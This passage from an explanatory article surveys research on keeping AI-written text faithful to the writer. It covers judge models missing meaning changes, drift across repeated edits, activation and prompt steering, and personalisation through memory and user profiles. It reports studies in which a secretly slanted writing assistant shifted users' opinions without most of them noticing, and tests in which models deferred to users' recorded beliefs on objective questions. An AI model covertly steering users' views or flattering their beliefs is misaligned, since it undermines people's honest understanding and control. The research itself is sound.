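Four judge models assessed whether the altered passage kept the meaning of the original. In the first version of the test, the planted change was the only difference. In the second, Gemma 4 31B, also one of the judges, had reworded everything except the sentence with the change. The third version reused these reworded passages but added a short checklist to the judge's instructions, telling it to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved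 the passage.

| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both versions, rewording raised wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, and the checklist lowered them by 24 to 76. Without the checklist, the judges seem to have assessed whether the passage as a whole still made the same point. In one case, DeepSeek approved a reworded passage even though its response mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same passage because of that change.

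The checklist's success is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. A review of 24 of the reworded passages found possible changes of meaning besides the planted one in 20 of them. A judge with a checklist may therefore have rejected a passage for another fault and missed the planted one. Kaliutau also did not test the judges on full rewrites that preserve the meaning, so the checklist might make them reject good rewrites too. The passages came from a collection chosen to contain clear changes, so the percentages don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary editing.

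Still, a checklist adds only one sentence to a prompt. For an important text, comparing each qualifier with the original by eye is safer, and tools that mark every edit make this much easier.

### After twenty edits

Most texts go through more than one round of changes, and each round can alter the meaning. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With the scientific sentences, most of the damage happened in the first round.

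Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, studied longer chains of edits to whole documents, from recipes and fiction to accounts and computer code. Each chain had 20 edits, arranged in ten pairs in which the second edit undoes the first. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so a program can measure the damage without anyone writing a correct answer.

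Across 19 models, documents lost about half of their content on average. The three best models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which preserved 81% of the content after 20 edits, Claude Opus 4.6 (73%) and GPT-5.4 (72%). Weaker models tended to delete content, while the best models' errors were mostly in content that remained, where a wrong number is harder to spot than a missing paragraph.

The damage rarely built up evenly. About 80% of it came from a few rounds that each cut the document's score by at least a tenth. GPT-5.4 had at least one such round in 55% of its chains. A user who finds the first few edits flawless may therefore stop checking too early.

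The damage was greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of documents of about 10,000. Letting the models use tools to edit files made the results slightly worse, although the researchers tested only a basic set-up.

These tasks are harsher than ordinary revision. Few people reorganise a whole document 20 times, and a birthday email is far shorter than the shortest document in the test. The scores also measure preserved content, which is closer to faithfulness than to intended meaning. And they are rising fast. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved 15% of the content, while GPT-5.4, from sixteen months later, preserved 72%. Still, the results are a good reason to keep the original draft and to ask for changes to one passage instead of a new version of the whole text.

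### When the writer's opinion moves too

In the cases so far, the text drifted from what the writer meant, but the writer's views can also shift toward the text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

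People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue its side in a given sentence. They wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggested text, so they weren't simply accepting whatever appeared. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. The effects were modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the task took about six minutes.

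Few people noticed. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

The researchers had made the slant extreme to test whether such influence was possible at all. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026) later covered more contentious subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people, and again found that opinions moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

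To study how the shift happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written a post with a slanted assistant, and showed them a replay of the session. Suggestions tended to appear before people had worked out what they wanted to say, and they switched from thinking about their own point to judging the suggestion. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. Participants usually accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, even if they would have made a different point themselves.

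One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The participant believed the problems described in the finished post were real, but had not set out to discuss them. The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people wrote more about the topics the assistant had brought up, including in the sentences they typed themselves. Those interviewed said they felt in control throughout because they could have rejected or changed anything.

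This makes intended meaning very hard to measure. Asking people for their opinion before they start writing can commit them to it and change the result. Jakesch and colleagues avoided this by asking participants at the end what they had believed beforehand, but even those recollections had shifted slightly toward the assistant's side.

Not every shift in meaning is a loss. Another interviewee agreed with some suggestions they hadn't thought of while writing. A friend who read the draft might have had the same effect, and few writers would object to that. But a friend usually admits to having an opinion and doesn't offer the same one to everyone writing about the subject.

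## How far can tone, topic and other broad qualities be steered?

The email to Jonas had every fact right but read like a legal notice. Changing a single word would not have fixed the tone, because warmth depends on many small choices throughout a text. Steering means pushing a text toward a broad quality such as a tone or topic. Users can steer with an instruction, and anyone who runs the model can also change the numbers inside it while it writes.

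### Labels and nudges

Before models could follow instructions reliably, some researchers trained them on labelled text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) put a control code such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews" in front of each training passage to mark its source. Their 1.63-billion-parameter model learned what kind of writing follows each code. Given the opening "A knife" and the horror code, it wrote a scene with a scream and a spider. With the reviews code, it wrote that the knife "does the job well" and rated it 4.0.

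Users could combine codes, and they could invent a web address to suggest an article's topic and date. But they could only use the kinds of label that the training data contained.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered GPT-2 without retraining it. Their method, PPLM, defines a topic by a list of words. Before each new token, the program does the following:

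1. It adds up the probabilities that GPT-2 gives to the words on the list.
2. It calculates which small change to the model's internal state would raise that total.
3. It makes the change, usually repeating these steps three to ten times, while keeping the predictions close to those of the original model.
4. It picks a token from the new probabilities.

Without the restraint in the third step, the text soon becomes unrealistic, because the program optimizes only for the topic. A strength setting controls how strongly the program steers the text toward that topic.

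Human raters judged 11.1% of the unmodified model's texts to be about the chosen topic, compared with 46.9% of the nudged texts. The share rose to 51.7% when the program also wrote several versions and kept the best. Fluency fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.52 out of 5. Related words that weren't on the list also became more common. A rival method, a simple form of keyword guidance that only raised the output probabilities of the listed words, reached 35.7%.

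### Adding a direction

PPLM works out a new nudge for every token. Activation steering usually calculates one push in advance and reuses it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers for every token, called activations. The version of GPT-2 known as GPT-2-XL has 1,600 numbers in each list. The usual recipe has three steps:

1. Run the model on texts that have the quality and texts that don't, and record the activations at one layer.
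2. Average each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is the direction.
3. While the model writes, add a multiple of the direction to the activations at that layer, and let the remaining layers carry on from there.

Researchers vary which activations they use for steering. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares activations taken from an instruction, an answer or both, and either from the last token or averaged over all tokens.

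Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 1,600. Two formal letters produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), which average (4, 1). Two casual letters produce (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). The direction for "formal" is the formal average minus the casual average, (2, −1).

Now the model is about to sign off the email to Jonas, and its activations (*x*, *y*) are (1, 4). In this simplified example, it has only three candidates for the next word. "Cheers" scores *y*, "Regards" scores *x* + *y*/2, and "Pursuant" scores 2*x* − 2*y*. The scores become probabilities as they did in the Keyword2Text example.

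| Multiple of the direction added | Activations | Cheers | Regards | Pursuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 4) | 73% | 27% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 | (3, 3) | 18% | 81% | 0.9% |
| 2 | (5, 2) | 0.9% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 3 | (7, 1) | less than 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

Each extra multiple of the push lowers the score of "Cheers" by 1 and raises "Regards" by 1.5 and "Pursuant" by 6. A small push makes the sign-off more formal, but a large one outweighs everything the model computed from the rest of the email and selects "Pursuant", the most formal word available, even though nobody signs off with it. In a real model, later layers make the effect less regular, but the text still breaks down. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that text from Qwen3.6-27B became less coherent as a uniform push got stronger.

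Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) that a single pair of prompts can be enough to create a steering direction. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and the model steered with this difference continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Steering GPT-2-XL with a direction for weddings raised the share of its texts containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

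One of these texts began "I went up to my friend and said" and then discussed an episode of something called "Wedding Season". It was on topic but mentioned no couple, date or venue.

### From enthusiasm to "hooray"

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how specific a goal can be before steering fails. Their test, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and features of language, each at three levels of specificity. For sentiment, one first-level goal is to sound enthusiastic. The second level requires the model to do so with celebratory emphasis, and the third requires it to use the word "hooray".

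They steered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it met the goal. The table averages the published scores over the three models and three subject areas.

| Method | Broad quality | Manner of expression | Specific wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Difference of averages | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
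| Direction trained on pairs of answers | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Both kinds of direction did slightly better than an instruction at steering a broad quality. But the difference of averages was no better at producing specific wording than leaving the model alone, even though the researchers had calculated it from answers with and without that wording. Steering more strongly made the answers worse in other ways, and the required wording often still didn't appear.

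A direction for "formal" can't encode a date or a name. It is averaged over formal letters that mention many different dates and people, so it mostly captures what the letters have in common. Everyone who wants formal text can use the same direction, so it can't contain one user's appointment. Adding more of it makes the email more formal but no more specific. The direction also acts on every token, whereas "13 March" has to appear once, in the right place.

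Specific information can be added to a model's activations. Turner and colleagues describe 2022 work by Subramani and colleagues, who searched for a separate vector for each sentence and got the model to reproduce the sentences almost perfectly. But finding the vector requires the finished sentence, which a writer could paste in directly.

### When one quality moves others

A difference of averages captures everything that tends to differ between the two groups of texts. If the formal letters are also longer and contain fewer jokes, steering with that direction may also make the output longer and less humorous.

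*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 67 behaviours, including being concise, taking initiative and admitting uncertainty. In each model, about 50 of the behaviours responded reliably to steering. The researchers steered these one at a time, at several strengths, and had a judge model score every answer on all 67 behaviours.

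Steering one behaviour also changed another in between 33 and 50% of the pairs tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, which is small but well above the 0.007 or so produced by random directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed nine.

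Most of the variation was in how elaborate or terse the answers were. Someone who wants only a more helpful tone may therefore also get a longer email.

The side effects of steering aren't always symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering directions can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in either order. Ong and colleagues instead predicted side effects from the unsteered model's activations. For the largest predicted effects, they were right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases.

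These scores depend heavily on the judge. Scores from a second judge model agreed closely with those from the first, but people who rated the texts blind produced the same ordering as the first judge for only four of 15 main behaviours.

### Prompts have side effects too

A request in plain words can also change more than the user wanted. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite news articles, social media posts and other texts to change their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length. Programs measured all four qualities on scales from 0 to 1, so the results didn't depend on a language model's judgment.

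The study measures two kinds of error. Miscalibration is how far the model overshoots or undershoots the requested change in a quality, as a share of that change. Orthogonality is the share of the model's change that affected qualities the user didn't ask to change.

Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The model produces a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. Difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, and the total movement was √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.

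Llama 3.3 70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718, the best of the models when each had one attempt. Larger models missed the target by less. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut Llama 3.1's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455 but barely reduced side effects. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. It did worse when asked to move these two qualities in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal, than when asked to move them in the same direction.

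Chang and colleagues tried several remedies, mostly on the small Llama 3.1 8B:

- More detailed prompts helped it hit the target, but side effects remained severe.
- Writing four versions and keeping the one closest to the goal gave a lower total error than a single attempt by GPT-4.1. After that, each doubling of the number of versions brought little further improvement.
- Further training with only two qualities, difficulty and formality, cut the average total error from 0.300 to 0.119. Side effects did not fall. Before training, though, the model had avoided some of them by copying out the original text unchanged in 13% of cases.

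The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test deliberately includes combinations that few people request. A user who wants a more difficult text may also be happy for it to sound more formal. But the results support checking the qualities that should have stayed the same as well as the one that should have changed.

### Prompt or internal state?

The broadest comparison so far favours prompts over activation steering. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They measured the intended quality as well as fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. No form of activation steering had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall.

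The table shows some of their results for the smaller model with English prompts. A judge model scored each measure from 0 to 2, and the numbers are changes from the unsteered model's scores.

| Method | Intended quality | Relevance to the request | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each quality | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Difference of averages | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Learned push that varies by token | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 |

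The last method comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*. They compared a model's activations with and without a steering instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary activation steering applies the same strength at every token. For example, an instruction to be formal may strongly affect the sign-off but barely affect the middle of "Café Ludmila". So they trained a small add-on that uses the model's activations to set the steering strength for each token.

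Heyman and Vandeputte found that this method compared favourably with prompting on two of three tests. Yang and colleagues also found a stronger effect on the intended quality, but they used a wider set of measures and found a drawback. The method still pushes along a single direction, which Heyman and Vandeputte say doesn't suit every instruction.

One practical advantage of activation steering is that the user can adjust its strength gradually. With a prompt, the user has to choose between wordings such as "slightly more formal" and "much more formal", which the model may interpret differently from the user.

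### Turning up the prompt

In *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (January 2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues present a method that adds a strength setting to an ordinary prompt. They start from the observation that it is hard to stop chat models from sounding like helpful assistants. One model was told to play a six-year-old, but when asked for the melting point of iron, it answered 1,538 degrees Celsius.

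Their program makes two predictions for each token. One uses the system prompt that describes the desired behaviour, and the other uses a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then amplifies the difference, much as context-aware decoding does with supplied facts:

$$\text{score}(y) = z_{\text{system}}(y) + \alpha\,\big[z_{\text{system}}(y) - z_{\text{default}}(y)\big]$$

Here *z* is the model's score for token *y* before it turns the scores into probabilities, and α is the strength. Suppose there are two possible answers, "really hot" and "1,538 degrees". When playing a child, the model gives them probabilities of 30% and 70%. With the default prompt, it gives them 2% and 98%. With α = 1, the probability of "really hot" rises from 30% to 90%.

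In tests on five open models, the method had its largest effects where the request conflicted with the model's usual assistant style. Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91% of a set of maths problems even when told to imitate a weak student. It solved 31.5% with α = 1 and 11% with α = 2. When the same model had to write like people of various ages, its average error in reading level fell from 3.4 school grades to 1.8 with α = 2.

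Too much amplification also worsens performance here. With α = 1, all five models improved by 1 to 9 percentage points at following precise instructions about format and wording. With α = 2, four of the five did worse than with no amplification. The share of problems Qwen-2.5-14B solved when told to imitate a strong student also fell from 92.5% to 75.5%. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1.

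The wording of the default prompt also matters. When told to stick to one subject, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 18% of ordinary off-topic questions. Setting α = 1 raised this to 61%, but reduced the share of on-topic questions it accepted from 99% to 73%. When the researchers replaced the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behavior, in which an assistant answers everything regardless of its role, the model refused 44% of the off-topic questions and still accepted 98% of the on-topic ones.

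The method roughly doubles the computation, and users of a hosted chat service can't apply it themselves. But it amplifies a prompt written in ordinary words, unlike a direction for "formal", and that prompt can also contain the date and the name of the café.

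## Would a model fitted to one user give more control?

Users have to repeat their standing preferences in the prompt for every new text. Three of the phone users asked instead for a model adapted to the individual writer. Such a user-specific model draws on one person's past writing, preferences or personal information. Methods for building one differ widely in how much data they need.

### A second model for each user

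Gmail's Smart Compose offers to finish sentences as people type. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, describe how Google personalised it. A large model trained on billions of emails serves everyone, and each user also gets a small model trained on the emails they sent over the past few months. The small one is an n-gram model, which counts the words that have followed the last few words in the user's own emails. If it hasn't seen a sequence often enough, it falls back on a shorter one. At every step, the program mixes the two models' probabilities:

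$$P_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,P_{\text{personal}} + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{global}}$$

Suppose our writer often meets friends at Café Ludmila. After "Café", the personal model gives "Ludmila" a probability of 30%, while the global model gives it 1 in 100,000. With α = 0.4, the mix gives it 12%.

Google tried 11 values of α, which sets the mix of a global model and a personal one, and the suggestions at 0.4 most often matched what people went on to write. On its own, the global model doesn't capture a person's vocabulary, and the personal model is much worse at ordinary sentences. On a test account, the global model continued "Will this work for sm" with "all group?", while the mix completed the last word as "smartcompose".

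After Gmail launched the personal model, people accepted suggestions about 6% more often, and exact matches with their own text rose by about 10%. These gains are modest, but the model was also limited. It had to use little storage and take little computation to retrain because Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users.

### Past writing in the prompt

Current models can pick up a user's habits from examples, without any training on that user. A program searches the person's past texts for those most useful for the new task and puts them in the prompt. It can search by shared words, by similar meaning or by date, and *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) compares all three. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) found that one method of searching by meaning took 10 to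 30 seconds per request and on many tasks did no better than searching by shared words.

Both papers use LaMP, a 2023 test by Salemi and colleagues that researchers still use in 2026. Its writing tasks include writing a news headline as the article's author would and rewording a tweet in the user's tone. The score measures how much the model's text overlaps with the words the person used. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) describes two versions of the test, one with new users and one with later texts by the same users.

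This approach needs little data. *Less Is Personal* (2026) retrieves at most 20 items per user and looks for the smallest sufficient set. But LaMP is a weak test of control over facts, because the article or tweet already supplies the facts and the user's history mostly affects the wording.

### Extra weights for each user

A developer can also train the model on one person's writing. Retraining all of a model's parameters for every user would be very expensive, so *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) trains a small set of extra parameters for each user and leaves the original ones unchanged.

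The method needs a lot of writing from each user, and the paper tested it on the 100 LaMP users with the longest histories. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catch Me If You Can?* that users typically provide only a few samples, and that keeping a separate model for each user is costly.

### Learning from corrections

Users produce another kind of data whenever they fix a draft. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, present a method called CIPHER that learns from these edits without changing the model's weights. For each new task, it does the following:

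1. It finds the most similar past tasks and looks up the preferences it recorded for them.
2. The language model merges these into one description, such as "informal, short, no closing", and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are more than slight, the language model writes a new description that would explain them, and the program stores it.

The method can start with no data at all, and the user can read and correct the stored descriptions.

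In the experiment, GPT-4 wrote 200 emails or 200 summaries and also played the user who edited them. The simulated user had different preferences for different kinds of text. Emails to friends had to be informal, while reports to superiors needed a professional greeting and closing. The researchers counted how many tokens the user had to insert, delete or replace.

| Tokens changed per text | Emails | Summaries |
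|---|---|---|
| No learning | 156 | 241 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 42 | 165 |
| True preference given in the prompt | 9 | 33 |

One rival method inferred a single preference from the first few texts and applied it to everything. For summaries, this led to more editing than no learning (326 tokens), because a style that suits one kind of text can make another worse.

A simulated user applies the same preferences every time, which real people may not do. In one check, three people edited summaries to fit preferences the researchers had given them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference in the prompt. Because the preferences weren't their own, the check doesn't show how well CIPHER would learn what they actually prefer.

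### How close the imitation gets

Wang and colleagues tested how well models imitate ordinary people's writing. They collected news articles, emails, forum posts and blog posts by 400 authors. They gave six models five samples of each author's writing and a summary of another text by that author, and asked the models to write that text in the author's style.

The researchers trained classifiers to recognise the authors. The table shows how often a classifier's five best guesses included the right author, for texts by Gemini 2.0 Flash and for texts the authors wrote themselves.

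| Kind of text | Model without samples | Model with five samples | Author's own texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blog posts | 20% | 44% | 96% |

Samples helped most with emails and blog posts, but the imitations of informal writing were still not close to the originals. The figures for news look impressive mainly because each journalist covers particular topics, which make the author identifiable even when the model has seen none of their work.

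Going from two writing samples to ten had little effect on any of the measures. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse, cutting the share of correctly attributed emails from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. Wang and colleagues suspect that such samples show too little of the author's range. The study used no human readers, and its models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

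Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates and students of leading American writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same from a prompt with instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on the author's complete works. Human readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing which one a person had written. The table gives the share of comparisons that the AI passage won, calculated from the published odds ratios.

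| Readers and question | AI with a prompt | AI trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Writing-programme readers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Writing-programme readers: better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better writing | 57% | 70% |

Training reversed the expert readers' judgment and removed much of the usual chatbot style. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the passages written from a prompt but only 3% of those from the trained models.

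The model's passages were compared with other people's imitations of the author, so the result doesn't mean that the model wrote better than Margaret Atwood. Few users have a body of work as large as an established author's. Training and generation together cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. At the prices the researchers assumed, even the cheapest case involved about 0.9 million tokens of training, equivalent to roughly 3,000 emails of 300 tokens each. Within the range they tested, imitations were no better for authors with more text, but the study can't show how little text would be enough.

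A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports that many of the writers were shaken to learn they had preferred the AI passages, and many then argued that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. A model trained on a person's books can reproduce their voice, but someone still has to tell it what the passage is about, as the detailed prompts in this study did.

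### Old habits and new facts

Past emails can show that our writer signs off with "Hugs", avoids exclamation marks and likes to meet at Café Ludmila. A model fitted to those emails is more likely to reproduce these habits in the next one. But the old emails don't mention the table the writer booked yesterday for Friday 13 March, so the model can't get that detail from them.

In the earlier count, picking out the café took 10 bits. At the 12% probability from the Smart Compose example, it takes about 3 bits. The date still takes 8.5 bits, no matter how many old emails the model has seen.

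Fitting a model to one user can make it harder to get a new fact into the text. If the writer has always met Jonas at 7 but booked the table for 8 this time, a model trained on their emails will be more likely than a general model to write 7. The writer and Jonas may also miss the mistake, because "See you at 7, as always" sounds so much like the writer.

Learning from edits has the same limit. When the writer changes "soon" to "on Friday 13 March", the model can learn that this person likes exact dates, but the date itself won't be useful in emails written a few weeks later.

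A model fitted to one user helps mainly with the wishes that are hardest to put into words, such as sounding like oneself, and with facts that come up repeatedly.

### Personal details in the wrong place

Chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already keep notes about their users between conversations. They usually store facts and preferences from past chats as short statements and add them to the prompt of every new conversation (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *PersistBench*). A vegetarian, for example, doesn't have to mention their diet each time they ask for a recipe.

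It is hard to know when a note about a user matters. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes Sichuan food. This preference is irrelevant to a question about the weather and may or may not matter when the user orders dinner. But if the user is vegetarian, that always matters when they order food.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 notes. They tested whether the models let notes from one area of life intrude on a question about another, deferred to the user's recorded beliefs when the question called for an objective answer, and used the notes they needed. The table shows the failure rates for five of the models.

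| Model | Irrelevant notes intruded | Deferred to recorded beliefs | Didn't fully use needed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |

Across all 18 models, the median rate was 53% for intrusion and 98% for deference. These rates are much higher than a user would see in everyday chats, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that make models fail, and in the first two tests they counted a failure if any one of three answers showed the fault. The differences between models are more informative. Some models, such as GPT-4o, rarely let notes intrude but also neglected useful ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well at both.

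Filtering the notes before the model sees them involves the same trade-off. When a program passed on only notes that closely resembled the question, intrusion fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use needed notes rose from 20% to 97%. A language model did better at selecting the notes, cutting intrusion from 50% to 31% while failures to use needed notes rose from 19% to 27%.

Grouping the notes by area of life, instead of listing them in one block, also helps a little. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the best version of this method reduced intrusion by 8.8% on average across seven models without making the notes less useful.

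More elaborate memory systems can make the problem worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models avoid needlessly bringing up personal details, flattering the user and repeating themselves. Adding a memory system lowered the scores by 26 to 61%. Part of that drop is automatic, since a model without notes has no personal details to bring up, but scores also differed between memory systems. With GPT-4o mini, a system that simply retrieved old passages scored 56 out of 100, while MemOS, which organises memories in a more complex structure, scored 42. On a separate test of recall, MemOS did better, scoring 78 to simple retrieval's 49.

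Hu and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that, after adjusting for length, the models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) adds that an assistant can remember the right thing and still use it too often or in front of the wrong people. If a service has noted that our writer is getting divorced, the birthday email might tell Jonas that good friends matter in hard times. The statement may be true and kind, but the writer didn't ask for it, so the memory has reduced the writer's control as defined here.

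### A profile the user can edit

Users can correct such notes more easily if they can see them. *GhostWriter* (Yeh, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental text editor of the same name, built on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The editor keeps two pages about the current writing project, which the user can open and edit like ordinary documents.

The style page describes the tone, voice, word choice, and sentence and paragraph structure the tool aims for. After every 100 new characters, a language model analyses the text and rewrites this description if the style has changed enough. Users can also highlight a passage, mark it as liked or disliked, and say why. Background facts, such as the appointment with Jonas, go on the context page, which only the user can change.

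Eighteen employees of a large technology company who write a lot at work tried GhostWriter in two one-hour sessions. They polished a travel article in the first session and wrote a short story in a style they chose in the second. The style description changed about seven times per task, and roughly half of those changes were automatic.

On average, participants rated "I felt in control of the experience" at 4.00 out of 5 and "The system is learning from me" at 4.17. They rated their sense of owning the result lower, at 3.44. They had no ordinary assistant to compare the system with, so the ratings don't show how much the profile contributed.

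The style page could preserve participants' style preferences from one paragraph to the next, but they still had to specify new content themselves. Of their 97 prompts for new text, 42 asked for additional content. Another 134 prompts dealt with a selected passage, and 53 of those asked the tool to expand it, in one case by adding a second character named Bob.

The most common request, from 11 people, was for finer control over the generated text, such as accepting only part of it. Eight wanted to store several styles or start from templates, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that using one preference for everything works badly. One person complained that the tool took the context page too literally instead of using it to create a story.

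### When every correction is costly

Some people who can't speak use a device that reads out what they type, which researchers call augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). *KWickChat* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that these users produce 1 to 25 words a minute, depending on the disability and the device, compared with 150 to 200 for people who speak. Deleting a wrong sentence takes a lot of effort for someone who types by looking at letters on a screen.

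KWickChat combines the two things the phone users asked for, keywords and a model with information about the user. It is a version of GPT-2 trained on 11,000 dialogues. The user types a few keywords, and the model turns them into four possible sentences using the conversation so far and a short list of personal facts.

According to the list in one example, the user listens to rap music and has a pet named Charlie. When asked who they are, the user enters "philip charlie listening music". One suggestion is that Philip is listening to rap with his pet Charlie. The personal facts saved the user from typing "rap" and "pet", but the sentence would be false if Philip were listening to Bach.

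In another example, the user likes remodelling homes, hunting and shooting a bow, and enters "remodel bow hunting". Two of the four suggestions say that the user doesn't have a bow, and the other two mention only remodelling. The keywords alone don't show whether the user has a bow.

In an evaluation without AAC users, Shen and colleagues calculated that KWickChat could save about 71% of keystrokes if a word error rate of up to 0.65 is acceptable. That is 65 wrong, missing or extra words for every 100 in the intended sentence. Two judges also compared 400 generated sentences with the intended ones. For the best suggestion in each set, both judges' median rating for closeness of meaning was 4 out of 5.

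In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) asked twelve such users to try a language model's suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about their lives and asking for help. The users thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but they cared that the phrases reflected their own style and preferences.

### Initials instead of keywords

SpeakFaster lets the user decide on every word but type only the first letter of each. In *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) give the example "ishpitb", which the model expands to "I saw him play in the bedroom". The model offers five candidates. If none is right, the user can spell out all or part of one word and get five new candidates. If only one word is wrong, such as "backyard" for "bedroom", the user can select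 it and choose another word with the same first letter. In the worst case, the user types every word in full, so they can still write any sentence.

The researchers simulated this on everyday dialogues, using sentences of up to ten words. Given the conversation so far, the model produced exactly the intended sentence from the initials about two-thirds of the time. Without the conversation, it did so about half as often. The model wasn't fitted to individual users, so the improvement came from what the two people had just said to each other.

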